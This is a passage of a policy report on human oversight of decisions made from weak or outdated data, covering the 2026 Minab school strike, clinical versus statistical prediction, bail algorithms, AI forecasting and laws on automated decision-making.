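On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Sources disagree on how many people died. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving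 strike that hit Iranian school*. A Bloomberg investigation, carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The US government had not confirmed any figure when the Pentagon announced a formal investigation in March, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*.

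On 11 March, the New York Times (2026) reported the investigation's preliminary findings, citing officials and others familiar with them, that the United States had hit the school by mistake. According to the findings, officers at Central Command, which was running the war, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency that still labelled the building a military target. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. The newspaper also studied satellite images and found that the building had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that the school later had public entrances and a painted sports field. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had verified the old data.

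In July, CNN reported, citing three sources, that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development system had marked some Iranian records as years old and in need of checking, and that senior commanders had approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. A senior officer had to approve such a site before it could go on the strike list, according to LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν*, a Greek summary of the report. Straight Arrow News reported that US officials neither confirmed nor denied the account.

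Analysts had not had time to update every record. According to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, they started with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites largely unverified. That order makes sense for missile launchers, which may have moved, but works badly for a building whose use has changed.

In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the internal investigation had described a chain of smaller failures. An analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, and the people choosing targets may never have seen this warning. The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, Palantir's targeting and command software, and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why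 they expected this is unclear. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The accounts of ignored and unseen warnings may both be true. Commanders could have overridden general alerts about old records without knowing of the analyst's specific note, and the staff who trusted Maven may not have been the people who saw the alerts. No published finding settles this. The difference affects the remedy, because connecting the two databases would have revealed the note but would not stop a commander from approving a target whose record already has a warning.

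The target also passed through several stages of review, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such reviews have traditionally involved analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If six reviewers each independently miss half of all errors, about one error in 64 gets past all of them. If all six rely on the same record and assume that somebody else has verified it, having six reviewers gives almost no protection.

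Time and staff were also short. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut some steps in preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the school site. At half an hour per target, one person would have needed 500 hours to check 1,000 targets. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

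The military made a similar error without such software in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The New York Times reported that the CIA had identified the wrong building from old maps and that military planners assumed the agency had verified the site.

### What is known about AI's role in Minab

In March, officials attributed the error to people and told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. In September, Bloomberg's sources named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. The statements are compatible, since people can rely too much on software that works as its maker intended. Both come from anonymous officials, and no published report supports the later one.

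According to Bloomberg, the building was already misclassified in the military's records before Maven processed the target. People approved the strike, and none of these reports describes software that chose to attack by itself. The case is therefore evidence that bad data can survive human approval, not that a machine with authority to act caused the deaths. It is not known whether Maven displayed any warning about the site, how highly it ranked the target, or whether slower preparation would have led someone to look at recent images. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly, and no report has tied Claude to this target.

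The US government has been slow to give its own account. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the school stood on an active Revolutionary Guards missile base, as Baykan Atalay (2026) reported for the Anadolu Agency. That claim is hard to reconcile with the satellite images of a fence and separate entrances. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that for months military leaders had put off ordering a standard intelligence review that would help explain the mistake.

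In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

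In mid-October, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing and that it had "no updates to announce at this time". Officials had told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Others said advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

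Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Such software could have caught the error in Minab if it had access to the analyst's note or to recent images of the playground. It would have had the same difficulty as a human reviewer if it had only the old record.

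## Whether people interpret weak data better

People who want humans in charge of decisions made on poor data usually argue that a person can sense when something is wrong, as an analyst may even with only an old record of a building. A person may know a fact that the data omit, such as that it is market day. She may notice that a record is absurd, such as one showing that a student earned exactly the same amount in all 26 fortnights of a year. She can telephone someone and ask. She may also know how the data came about, for example that airline passenger data show the journeys people intended to make.

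These are good reasons to expect people to do better, and an agency can test that expectation. If it is correct, a person who disagrees with a machine about a case should be right often enough to make her overrides worthwhile. To check this, the agency has to log the disagreements and find out who was right in each one, including those where the decision would normally prevent anyone from seeing the outcome.

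### The broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of what a formula can miss. Recht (2025) retells it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table doesn't record injuries, so it still gives 90 per cent, while anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance close to zero.

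Adding a column for broken legs would hardly help, because the professor has probably never broken a leg before and the table would have no examples of such Fridays. A person doesn't need those examples, since she knows how a broken leg affects someone's evening plans.

Meehl accepted that experts can spot such things, but he insisted that their hunches should face the same test as a formula. Once an expert has made a definite guess, Meehl wrote, "we can check up on him actuarially".

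Suppose that over 1,000 Fridays the professor goes to the cinema 900 times, and that a broken leg explains ten of his 100 absences. The table predicts that he will go every time, so it is right 900 times. An observer who overrides it only for the broken leg is right 910 times. If she also overrides it on 50 other Fridays because he looked tired or it was raining, and these signs are unrelated to whether he goes, she loses about 45 correct predictions and gains about five, so she is right about 870 times. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, her overrides help only when more than half of them are correct.

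### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which Green acknowledged as evidence in favour of human oversight, provided an accidental test of whether staff can spot a machine's mistakes. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. From August 2016, workers also saw a risk score from 1 to 20, based on hundreds of pieces of administrative data about the family. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the tool marked the call for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

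Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so it calculated some scores from false inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. They excluded calls that the law required staff to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals.

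Staff overrode some of the tool's wrong flags but followed more than half. They investigated 66 per cent of the calls it marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it marked wrongly.

Staff were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. When a call deserved a mandatory flag, staff were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low.

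If staff decide not to investigate a call, there are no findings to show whether the family needed help. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore judged the decisions mainly against the recalculated scores, but they also looked at what happened after investigations. In the band from 11 to 15, more than half of the investigated families with falsely low scores went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the others, so the workers had apparently recognised real needs.

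However, the workers had better data than the software. The fault corrupted the inputs to the score but left the records intact, and staff could still look up a family's history or rely on what the caller had told them. The study is good evidence that people can correct a machine when they have facts it lacks, but it provides little evidence on whether they interpret the same weak data better. The recalculated score was also only a prediction, so a worker who disagreed with it may have been right.

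The difference between 66 and 57 per cent doesn't prove that anyone noticed an error. A worker who ignored the score and listened to the caller would also have investigated fewer of the wrongly flagged families, because their situations were probably less alarming. Many of the errors were small, and the staff had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after its introduction would do as well.

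### Clinical and mechanical prediction

When experts and formulas use the same information, the evidence favours the formulas. Meehl called prediction by an expert's informal judgement "clinical" and prediction by a fixed procedure "mechanical". He limited his comparison to questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, and thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. The information could include interviews and an expert's own observations if someone recorded them in a form the formula could use.

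The earliest study he found was by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had held a job, and added up the scores. According to Recht, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also set a pass mark of ten and compared the resulting predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists.

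| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the count gave a prediction for every man. On these figures, the count only narrowly beat the better psychiatrist at predicting success and tied with the better one at predicting violations, but neither psychiatrist was good at both. The comparison can cover only men whom the board released, because men still in prison could not violate parole.

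Grove and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 such comparisons. By Recht's summary, mechanical prediction was clearly better in 46 per cent, about equal in 48 per cent, and clearly worse in fewer than 6 per cent. In a second review, of 48 comparisons, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), statistical methods did better in 52 per cent, clinicians did better in 10 per cent, and the rest were close. A meta-analysis can use only the outcomes that the original researchers saw, so pooling does not correct a study whose missing outcomes differed from the observed ones.

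In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout generalize the pattern into a "Golden Rule" that statistical formulas for social prediction are at least as reliable as human experts "when based on the same evidence". The rule does not cover the Allegheny case, because the staff did not have the same evidence as their tool.

Recht argues that Meehl's terms almost guaranteed the result. Take 100 prisoners with identical records, 30 of whom will reoffend. A formula that predicts "will not reoffend" for all of them is right 70 per cent of the time, and no method can beat that on average without information from outside the records. An expert who picks 30 of them as future offenders, but whose choices are unrelated to who will actually reoffend, is right $0.3\times0.3+0.7\times0.7=58$ per cent of the time.

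Recht calls the comparison a "rigged game" because scoring by averages determines which method wins. That complaint is reasonable from a doctor who cares about the patient in front of her, but less persuasive for an agency that decides thousands of cases and wants to minimise wrong decisions. The argument for the formula also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and a real formula has to estimate the 30 per cent from old cases. If there are only a dozen cases, or they are out of date, the formula may predict the wrong outcome for the whole group.

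In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that different professionals reach different decisions on the same case, and that one professional may decide the same case differently on another day. This inconsistency adds variance to any bias in the decisions. Suppose a caseworker's estimates of risk scatter by 20 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the case. Averaging the estimates of four independent caseworkers cuts the scatter to 10 points, and using a formula removes it, because identical records always get the same answer. Neither remedy corrects an error that everyone shares, such as one caused by relying on a ten-year-old record.

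### Judges and bail

American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home largely by predicting what the defendant would do if released. The selective labels problem complicates any test of these predictions. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed it in several ways in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), including by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

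Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. If cases are assigned at random, the two judges' defendants should be similar. A researcher can take the 90 whom the lenient judge released, use an algorithm to pick the ten riskiest for detention, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. Their outcomes are known because all of them were released. The researcher can't observe how the ten whom the lenient judge detained would have behaved, so a simulation that releases people like them has to assume how they would behave.

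In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people as judges did, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. They also found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time. These findings matter because judges might have been pursuing aims other than reducing overall crime, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally.

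A judge who is less accurate than an algorithm might still improve its predictions by correcting its worst mistakes. But according to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl's book reported that guidance counsellors who adjusted an actuarial prediction tended to make it less accurate, though the result was borderline statistically significant.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested such corrections on a much larger scale. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

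A judge may override the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people, which doesn't make her a worse forecaster. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 85 per cent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if she had instead released the 85 per cent with the lowest predicted risk.

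That estimate requires outcomes for people whom the algorithm would have released but the judges detained. The researchers again relied on near-random assignment. Among defendants below a given risk score, they measured how misconduct varied with the judges' release rates. If misconduct were 14 per cent among those released by judges who let out 80 per cent of the group, and 15 per cent for judges who let out 90 per cent, extending the line would give 16 per cent for a judge who let out everyone. The results held under several methods of extending the line. Without random assignment or any assumption about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

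Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides of the algorithm that were no better than random.

The successful judges resembled the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their advantage seems to have come from facts that the algorithm did not use. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges gave too much weight to uninformative details such as an out-of-state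 address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

The best judges could evidently recognise unusual facts that justified overriding the algorithm's prediction, while most of their colleagues saw such exceptions too often. A court would find it hard to give discretion only to the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them reliably.

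The study is a limited test of what people can contribute. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The algorithm also had fairly good data, since the jurisdiction had developed the algorithm from local cases and updated it several times. New arrests are an imperfect measure of new crimes, so a judge who allowed for heavy policing in a defendant's neighbourhood may have looked less accurate than she was.

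People may make better use of an AI's predictions when they have more information about the case. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient.

### Simple rules when cases are few

An agency with sparse data can also use a much simpler formula. Burgess gave all 21 of his factors the same weight instead of estimating how much each one mattered. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later explained why such crude rules do well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), he calls a linear formula "proper" if its weights are those that best fit the data, as in standard regression, and "improper" if they come from somewhere else. He recommended some improper formulas, including ones with equal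 weights.

Equal weights are usually wrong, but they don't depend on the accidents of a small sample. Suppose an outcome depends on $k$ unrelated factors, each measured on the same scale, with true weights $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_k$ and random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the factors follow bell curves, a regression fitted to $n$ cases has an average squared error on new cases that exceeds the unavoidable $\sigma^2$ by

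$$\frac{\sigma^2k}{n-k-1}$$

This is pure variance from estimating $k$ weights. A rule that gives every factor the same weight, and estimates only that one number, has an excess error of

$$\Delta+\frac{\sigma^2+\Delta}{n-2},\qquad \Delta=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\beta_j-\bar\beta)^2$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the average of the true weights. The rule pays a fixed price $\Delta$ for treating unequal factors as equal, but has very little variance. With ten factors, five with a true weight of 0.3 and five with 0.1, $\Delta$ is 0.10. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, the excess errors are as follows.

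| Past cases | Fitted weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The simple rule predicts better than the fitted formula with fewer than about 100 cases, but much worse with 500. It also does worse when one factor matters far more than the rest. If one weight is 1.1 and the other nine are 0.1, the average weight is unchanged, but with 50 cases the excess error of equal weights rises to 0.94, while that of the fitted formula stays at 0.26. Someone also has to know whether each factor raises or lowers the risk. If half raise it and half lower it, and nobody has allowed for this, adding them up cancels out most of the information.

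The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further and argues that people's mental shortcuts can beat complex statistical methods when the future is uncertain and data are scarce. One rule he and his colleagues studied, take-the-best, compares two options on the most informative clue and picks the one it favours, moving to the next clue only if the first favours neither. To guess which of two shops is more likely to be fraudulent, a bank might check only which opened more recently. The rule has few quantities to estimate, which keeps its variance low. It will do worse than a formula that uses more clues if the ignored clues together outweigh the best one and the bank has enough cases to estimate their weights.

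Gigerenzer's argument supports relying on people who consistently follow a good rule of thumb, but software can follow the same rule. The bail algorithm was a simple points score, yet Angelova and colleagues found that it predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more complex machine-learning model.

Simplicity addresses only the shortage of cases. A simple rule will reproduce biased or outdated records as faithfully as a complex one would.

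### Whether interpretation has to be human

Meehl's formulas could use only data entered in a table. A language model can read in a case note that the professor arrived on crutches and infer that he will probably stay at home, without any past Fridays to learn from. Recht notes that language models can process patients' electronic health records, so machines can read a growing range of material. Knowing about the broken leg therefore gives people an advantage only when the machine's data don't mention it.

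Forecasting contests test how well language models use background knowledge and scattered evidence. Models can't have memorised the answers because the events haven't happened yet. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs such contests, reported that professional human forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Among hundreds of entrants, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

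One contest with so many entrants can reward luck as well as skill. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes the tournaments as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The Forecasting Research Institute has better evidence from ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. In July 2026, it found that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. According to Telling the Future, parity here means the results were statistically indistinguishable, so either group could still be modestly better.

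Much of the AI systems' success comes from finding more evidence. For one question, a system read election results from Amharic documents on the Ethiopian electoral board's website, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to work out the Pope's travel plans. Telling the Future estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take the author a week. It also argues that models' intuitive judgement is generally worse than people's, but that this matters less than it used to because the models have time to look up how often similar things have happened.

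The blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) describes a forecast based on little direct evidence. Its author asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that a new philanthropic project would halve the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States by 2040. The system read 16 websites within two minutes and answered 7 per cent after five. It cited the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, the failure of 50 years of vaccine research, and how little some of these infections had declined during the pandemic lockdowns. It added that the country does not routinely count colds, so even a real reduction would be hard to prove. This last point is a form of interpretation, because it concerns how the data come about. The outcome in 2040 cannot by itself show whether 7 per cent was a good estimate.

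These results don't carry over easily to a system confined to a fixed record. A program that has only a claimant's annual income cannot read newsletters to find out which months she worked. Contest questions also have published answers, and the evidence usually comes from people who aren't trying to deceive the forecaster. A military targeting system may have neither advantage.

Decisions also depend on what will happen if the system acts, and AI has been weaker at such conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on questions that ask how likely one event is if another occurs. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts consulted for the post believed that AI had since improved but was still worse than the best human forecasters, though they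 had no recent measurement.

Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead. Suppose 60 per cent of the families whose payments an agency suspends turn out to have moved abroad. It would be wrong to expect the same rate if the agency suspended everybody's payments, because it chose those families for their suspicious travel records. The agency needs to know what suspension causes, and a person or a machine may be unable to learn that from records of past suspensions.

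Models also often fail to request the facts they lack, as the tests with missing instructions showed, whereas a careful official would telephone the claimant. Designers can have the software send a message and wait for the reply. The official keeps an advantage when only she can find out the missing fact, for instance by visiting the site or talking to a neighbour who wouldn't answer a machine.

### Someone to answer for the decision

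People can also object to automated decisions for reasons other than accuracy. A woman who loses her benefit may feel that she is owed an official who can explain why, listen to her objection and take responsibility for the result. Better software would not meet this demand. If software wrongly refused 5 per cent of eligible applicants and officials wrongly refused 8 per cent, having officials decide would mean three more wrongful refusals for every 100 eligible applicants. Someone who values an answerable official above all might still prefer that officials decide.

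The agency may be able to avoid it by having the software make the prediction and an official take responsibility for the decision. The official needs to see the evidence, understand the grounds for the refusal and have the power to reverse it, but she doesn't have to forecast better than the software. Australia's aged care assessors have no power to reverse the tool's results, so they can't answer for them in this sense.

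## What the law requires before a system decides alone

Some laws on automated decisions regulate the data, some restrict what a system may do alone, and some require a person to oversee it. The safeguards needed vary in the same way. Australia's aged care assessors needed the power to reverse a result, and HMRC's temporary staff needed a rule that someone check the wage records first.

### Standards for data

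The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include many that assess people for public benefits, credit or jobs. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the data used to train and test these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete.

The article addresses several of the defects described earlier. Developers must state what they assume the data measure, so the maker of the American hospital program would have had to defend cost as a measure of medical need. They must look for gaps and biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as with police patrols. They must also account for the place and population in which the system will operate.

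Article 10 covers the data that developers use to build and test a system, but a well-built system can still receive a false record about the person it is assessing. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty is weaker than a duty to check each record, because a representative database can still list an unemployed woman as employed.

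Some systems in this report would fall largely outside these rules. If a high-risk system does not learn from data, Article 10 applies only to the data used to test it. The Act's preamble excludes software that simply carries out rules written by people, which probably describes Robodebt's division of annual income by 26. The Act's category for credit scoring exempts the detection of financial fraud, and the Act does not apply to military systems.

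The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet binding. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

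### Verifying a match before cutting a benefit

An older American law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, regulates how agencies compare individual records. In 1977 the federal government compared its payroll with welfare rolls to find employees who were receiving improper payments, and such comparisons then spread. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022), a report for Congress, explains that legislators passed the Act partly because they feared that agencies would penalise people based on inaccurate information. The Act covers computerised matches that agencies use to decide eligibility for federal benefit programmes, recover payments made under them, or compare the records of federal staff.

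Under the text published by the US Department of Justice, an agency must do three things before it uses a match to stop, reduce or finally deny a payment:

1. It must independently verify the information.
2. It must send the person its findings and tell her that she can contest them.
3. It must wait for the response period set by the programme's own rules, or for 30 days if there is none.

Verification means investigating and confirming the specific facts behind the decision. For income or an asset, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person had access to it for her own use, and the period when she had it. An annual total does not show when the person had the income, so a scheme like Robodebt would have needed payslips or similar evidence. Nor is a bank deposit enough to confirm that the money was for her own use, because it might have been for a relative's funeral.

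The Act also applies when a state agency uses federal records. The federal government lets states search a national directory of newly hired workers to check claims for unemployment benefit. Ortiz quotes an agreement in which a state accepts that an entry in the directory does not conclusively prove that a person is employed, and that the state must verify the entry before cutting that person's benefit.

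Congress weakened the rule in 1990. An agency's Data Integrity Board, a committee of senior officials, can now waive verification if it has a "high degree of confidence" that the information is accurate and the information covers only a person's identity and the benefits another agency paid them. In 1991 the White House budget office proposed guidance on what justifies such confidence, but it never finalised it. An agency can also act before the notice period ends if waiting might endanger public health or safety.

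Many other matches fall outside the Act. Ortiz lists exemptions for research, law enforcement, taxes, certain matches involving prisoners or federal staff, and work by inspectors general on fraud and waste. The Act also doesn't cover matches against commercial data. An opinion article, The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, claims that federal protections for people facing automated decisions are almost never enforced, but gives no figures. The claim is hard to test because Ortiz found no central list of current matching programmes.

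Voter registration shows why the Act's scope matters. The federal SAVE system originally checked the immigration status of people applying for benefits. In 2025 the government connected it to Social Security records and let states check voters in bulk. NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026) reports that SAVE had checked more than 60 million voters by April 2026 and flagged 21,000 as potential noncitizens, some of them wrongly. If SAVE wrongly flagged one citizen in 10,000, about 6,000 flags would be false, more than a quarter of the total.

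The verification rule does not clearly protect these voters, since registering to vote is not a federal benefit. The League of Women Voters (2026), one of the organisations that sued over SAVE, invoked the matching rules only for SAVE's possible use in benefit decisions. According to the US Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), if SAVE cannot confirm that someone is a citizen, the state or local agency must contact her and ask for proof. Her reply can supply the missing fact, but she has to find the evidence herself, whereas the 1988 Act requires the agency to investigate.

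### Restrictions on acting alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

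Article 22 can apply to a firm that calculates a score even if another firm acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied a score to a lender, which then refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise companies could try to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between two firms. The lender could then be unable to explain the score, and the bureau would have no duty to explain it.

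The ruling makes it harder to claim that a person made a decision just because someone approved it. The ruling doesn't require the score to be accurate, but an applicant who can contest the score has a chance to report that the bureau confused her with someone else.

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction in the British version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. Organisations can now automate more of their significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about these decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. HMRC staff approved each suspension, but it is debatable whether approval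 without the wage records would meet that test.

In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the use of software to fire workers. It would have required employers who relied mainly on software for these decisions to assign a person to gather other relevant information. California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions addresses the same practice. Such a ban is weak by itself, because a manager might comply by reading the software's recommendation and approving it. The vetoed bill's duty to gather other information would have done more to correct a bad record.

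For weapons, the main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve every shot. The directive also requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or get further input from its operator. These two responses resemble the abstention and deferral methods described earlier.

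Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts certain supervised defences against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Operators have the least time to notice a wrong classification during these attacks. The directive would not have prevented the mistake in Minab, because people chose the target using records that contained an error.

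### Requirements for a reviewer

The AI Act's rule on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable a reviewer to monitor it, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must choose reviewers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). A court could perhaps read "support" to include access to other records, but this is not in the text.

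Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified it. Two reviewers who look at the same blurred image may make the same mistake, so the rule protects people best when the reviewers have different evidence. Governments can drop the requirement for policing, migration and border control if it counts as disproportionate under the law.

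Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies, sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. Systems in the lower two levels may decide alone, but Green notes that a person must make the final decision when a system is high-risk. Agencies must also check that their data are relevant, accurate and up to date. Unlike the American matching law, the directive does not require an agency to investigate the facts of each case before refusing someone.

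Australia has not yet settled its general rules. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. This was a policy decision, not a law, and ministers had not yet decided which systems the framework would cover, how appeals would work or who would enforce it, according to the Russian news report *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026).

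An independent member of parliament, Kate Chaney, introduced a more specific bill in September. According to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements, require a human override for high-risk systems, and create a public register. iTnews reported research by Australia's information commissioner that found only four of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so. Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More* explains that, from 10 December 2026, privacy policies must describe the automated decisions that significantly affect people.

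### Comparing verification with review

A duty to verify brings in facts that a reviewer with only the system's information lacks, but verifying takes time and money. Suppose an agency has 1,000 matches suggesting that people are receiving money they are not owed. Stopping a payment correctly saves 300, and stopping one wrongly causes harm worth 200. A reviewer who sees only the match costs 5 per case and approves every stop. Verification costs 20 per case and prevents nine in ten of the wrong stops, but the delay reduces the saving from each correct stop by 30.

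| Procedure | Net benefit if 40% of matches are wrong | Net benefit if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop payments at once | 100,000 | 275,000 |
| Add a reviewer who sees only the match | 95,000 | 270,000 |
| Verify first | 134,000 | 235,500 |

With these figures, verification is worthwhile when more than about 24 per cent of matches are wrong. But even if 40 per cent were wrong, an agency that ignores the harm to families would value immediate action at 180,000 and verification at 142,000, so it would have a reason to skip verification unless the law required it.

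Ortiz calculates that, under the 1988 Act, a new matching programme can't begin until at least 60 days after the agencies' boards approve the agreement. The boards normally need evidence that a programme will be cost-effective, but they can waive this requirement. The analysis for one group of health-insurance matches did not show that the savings would cover the cost.

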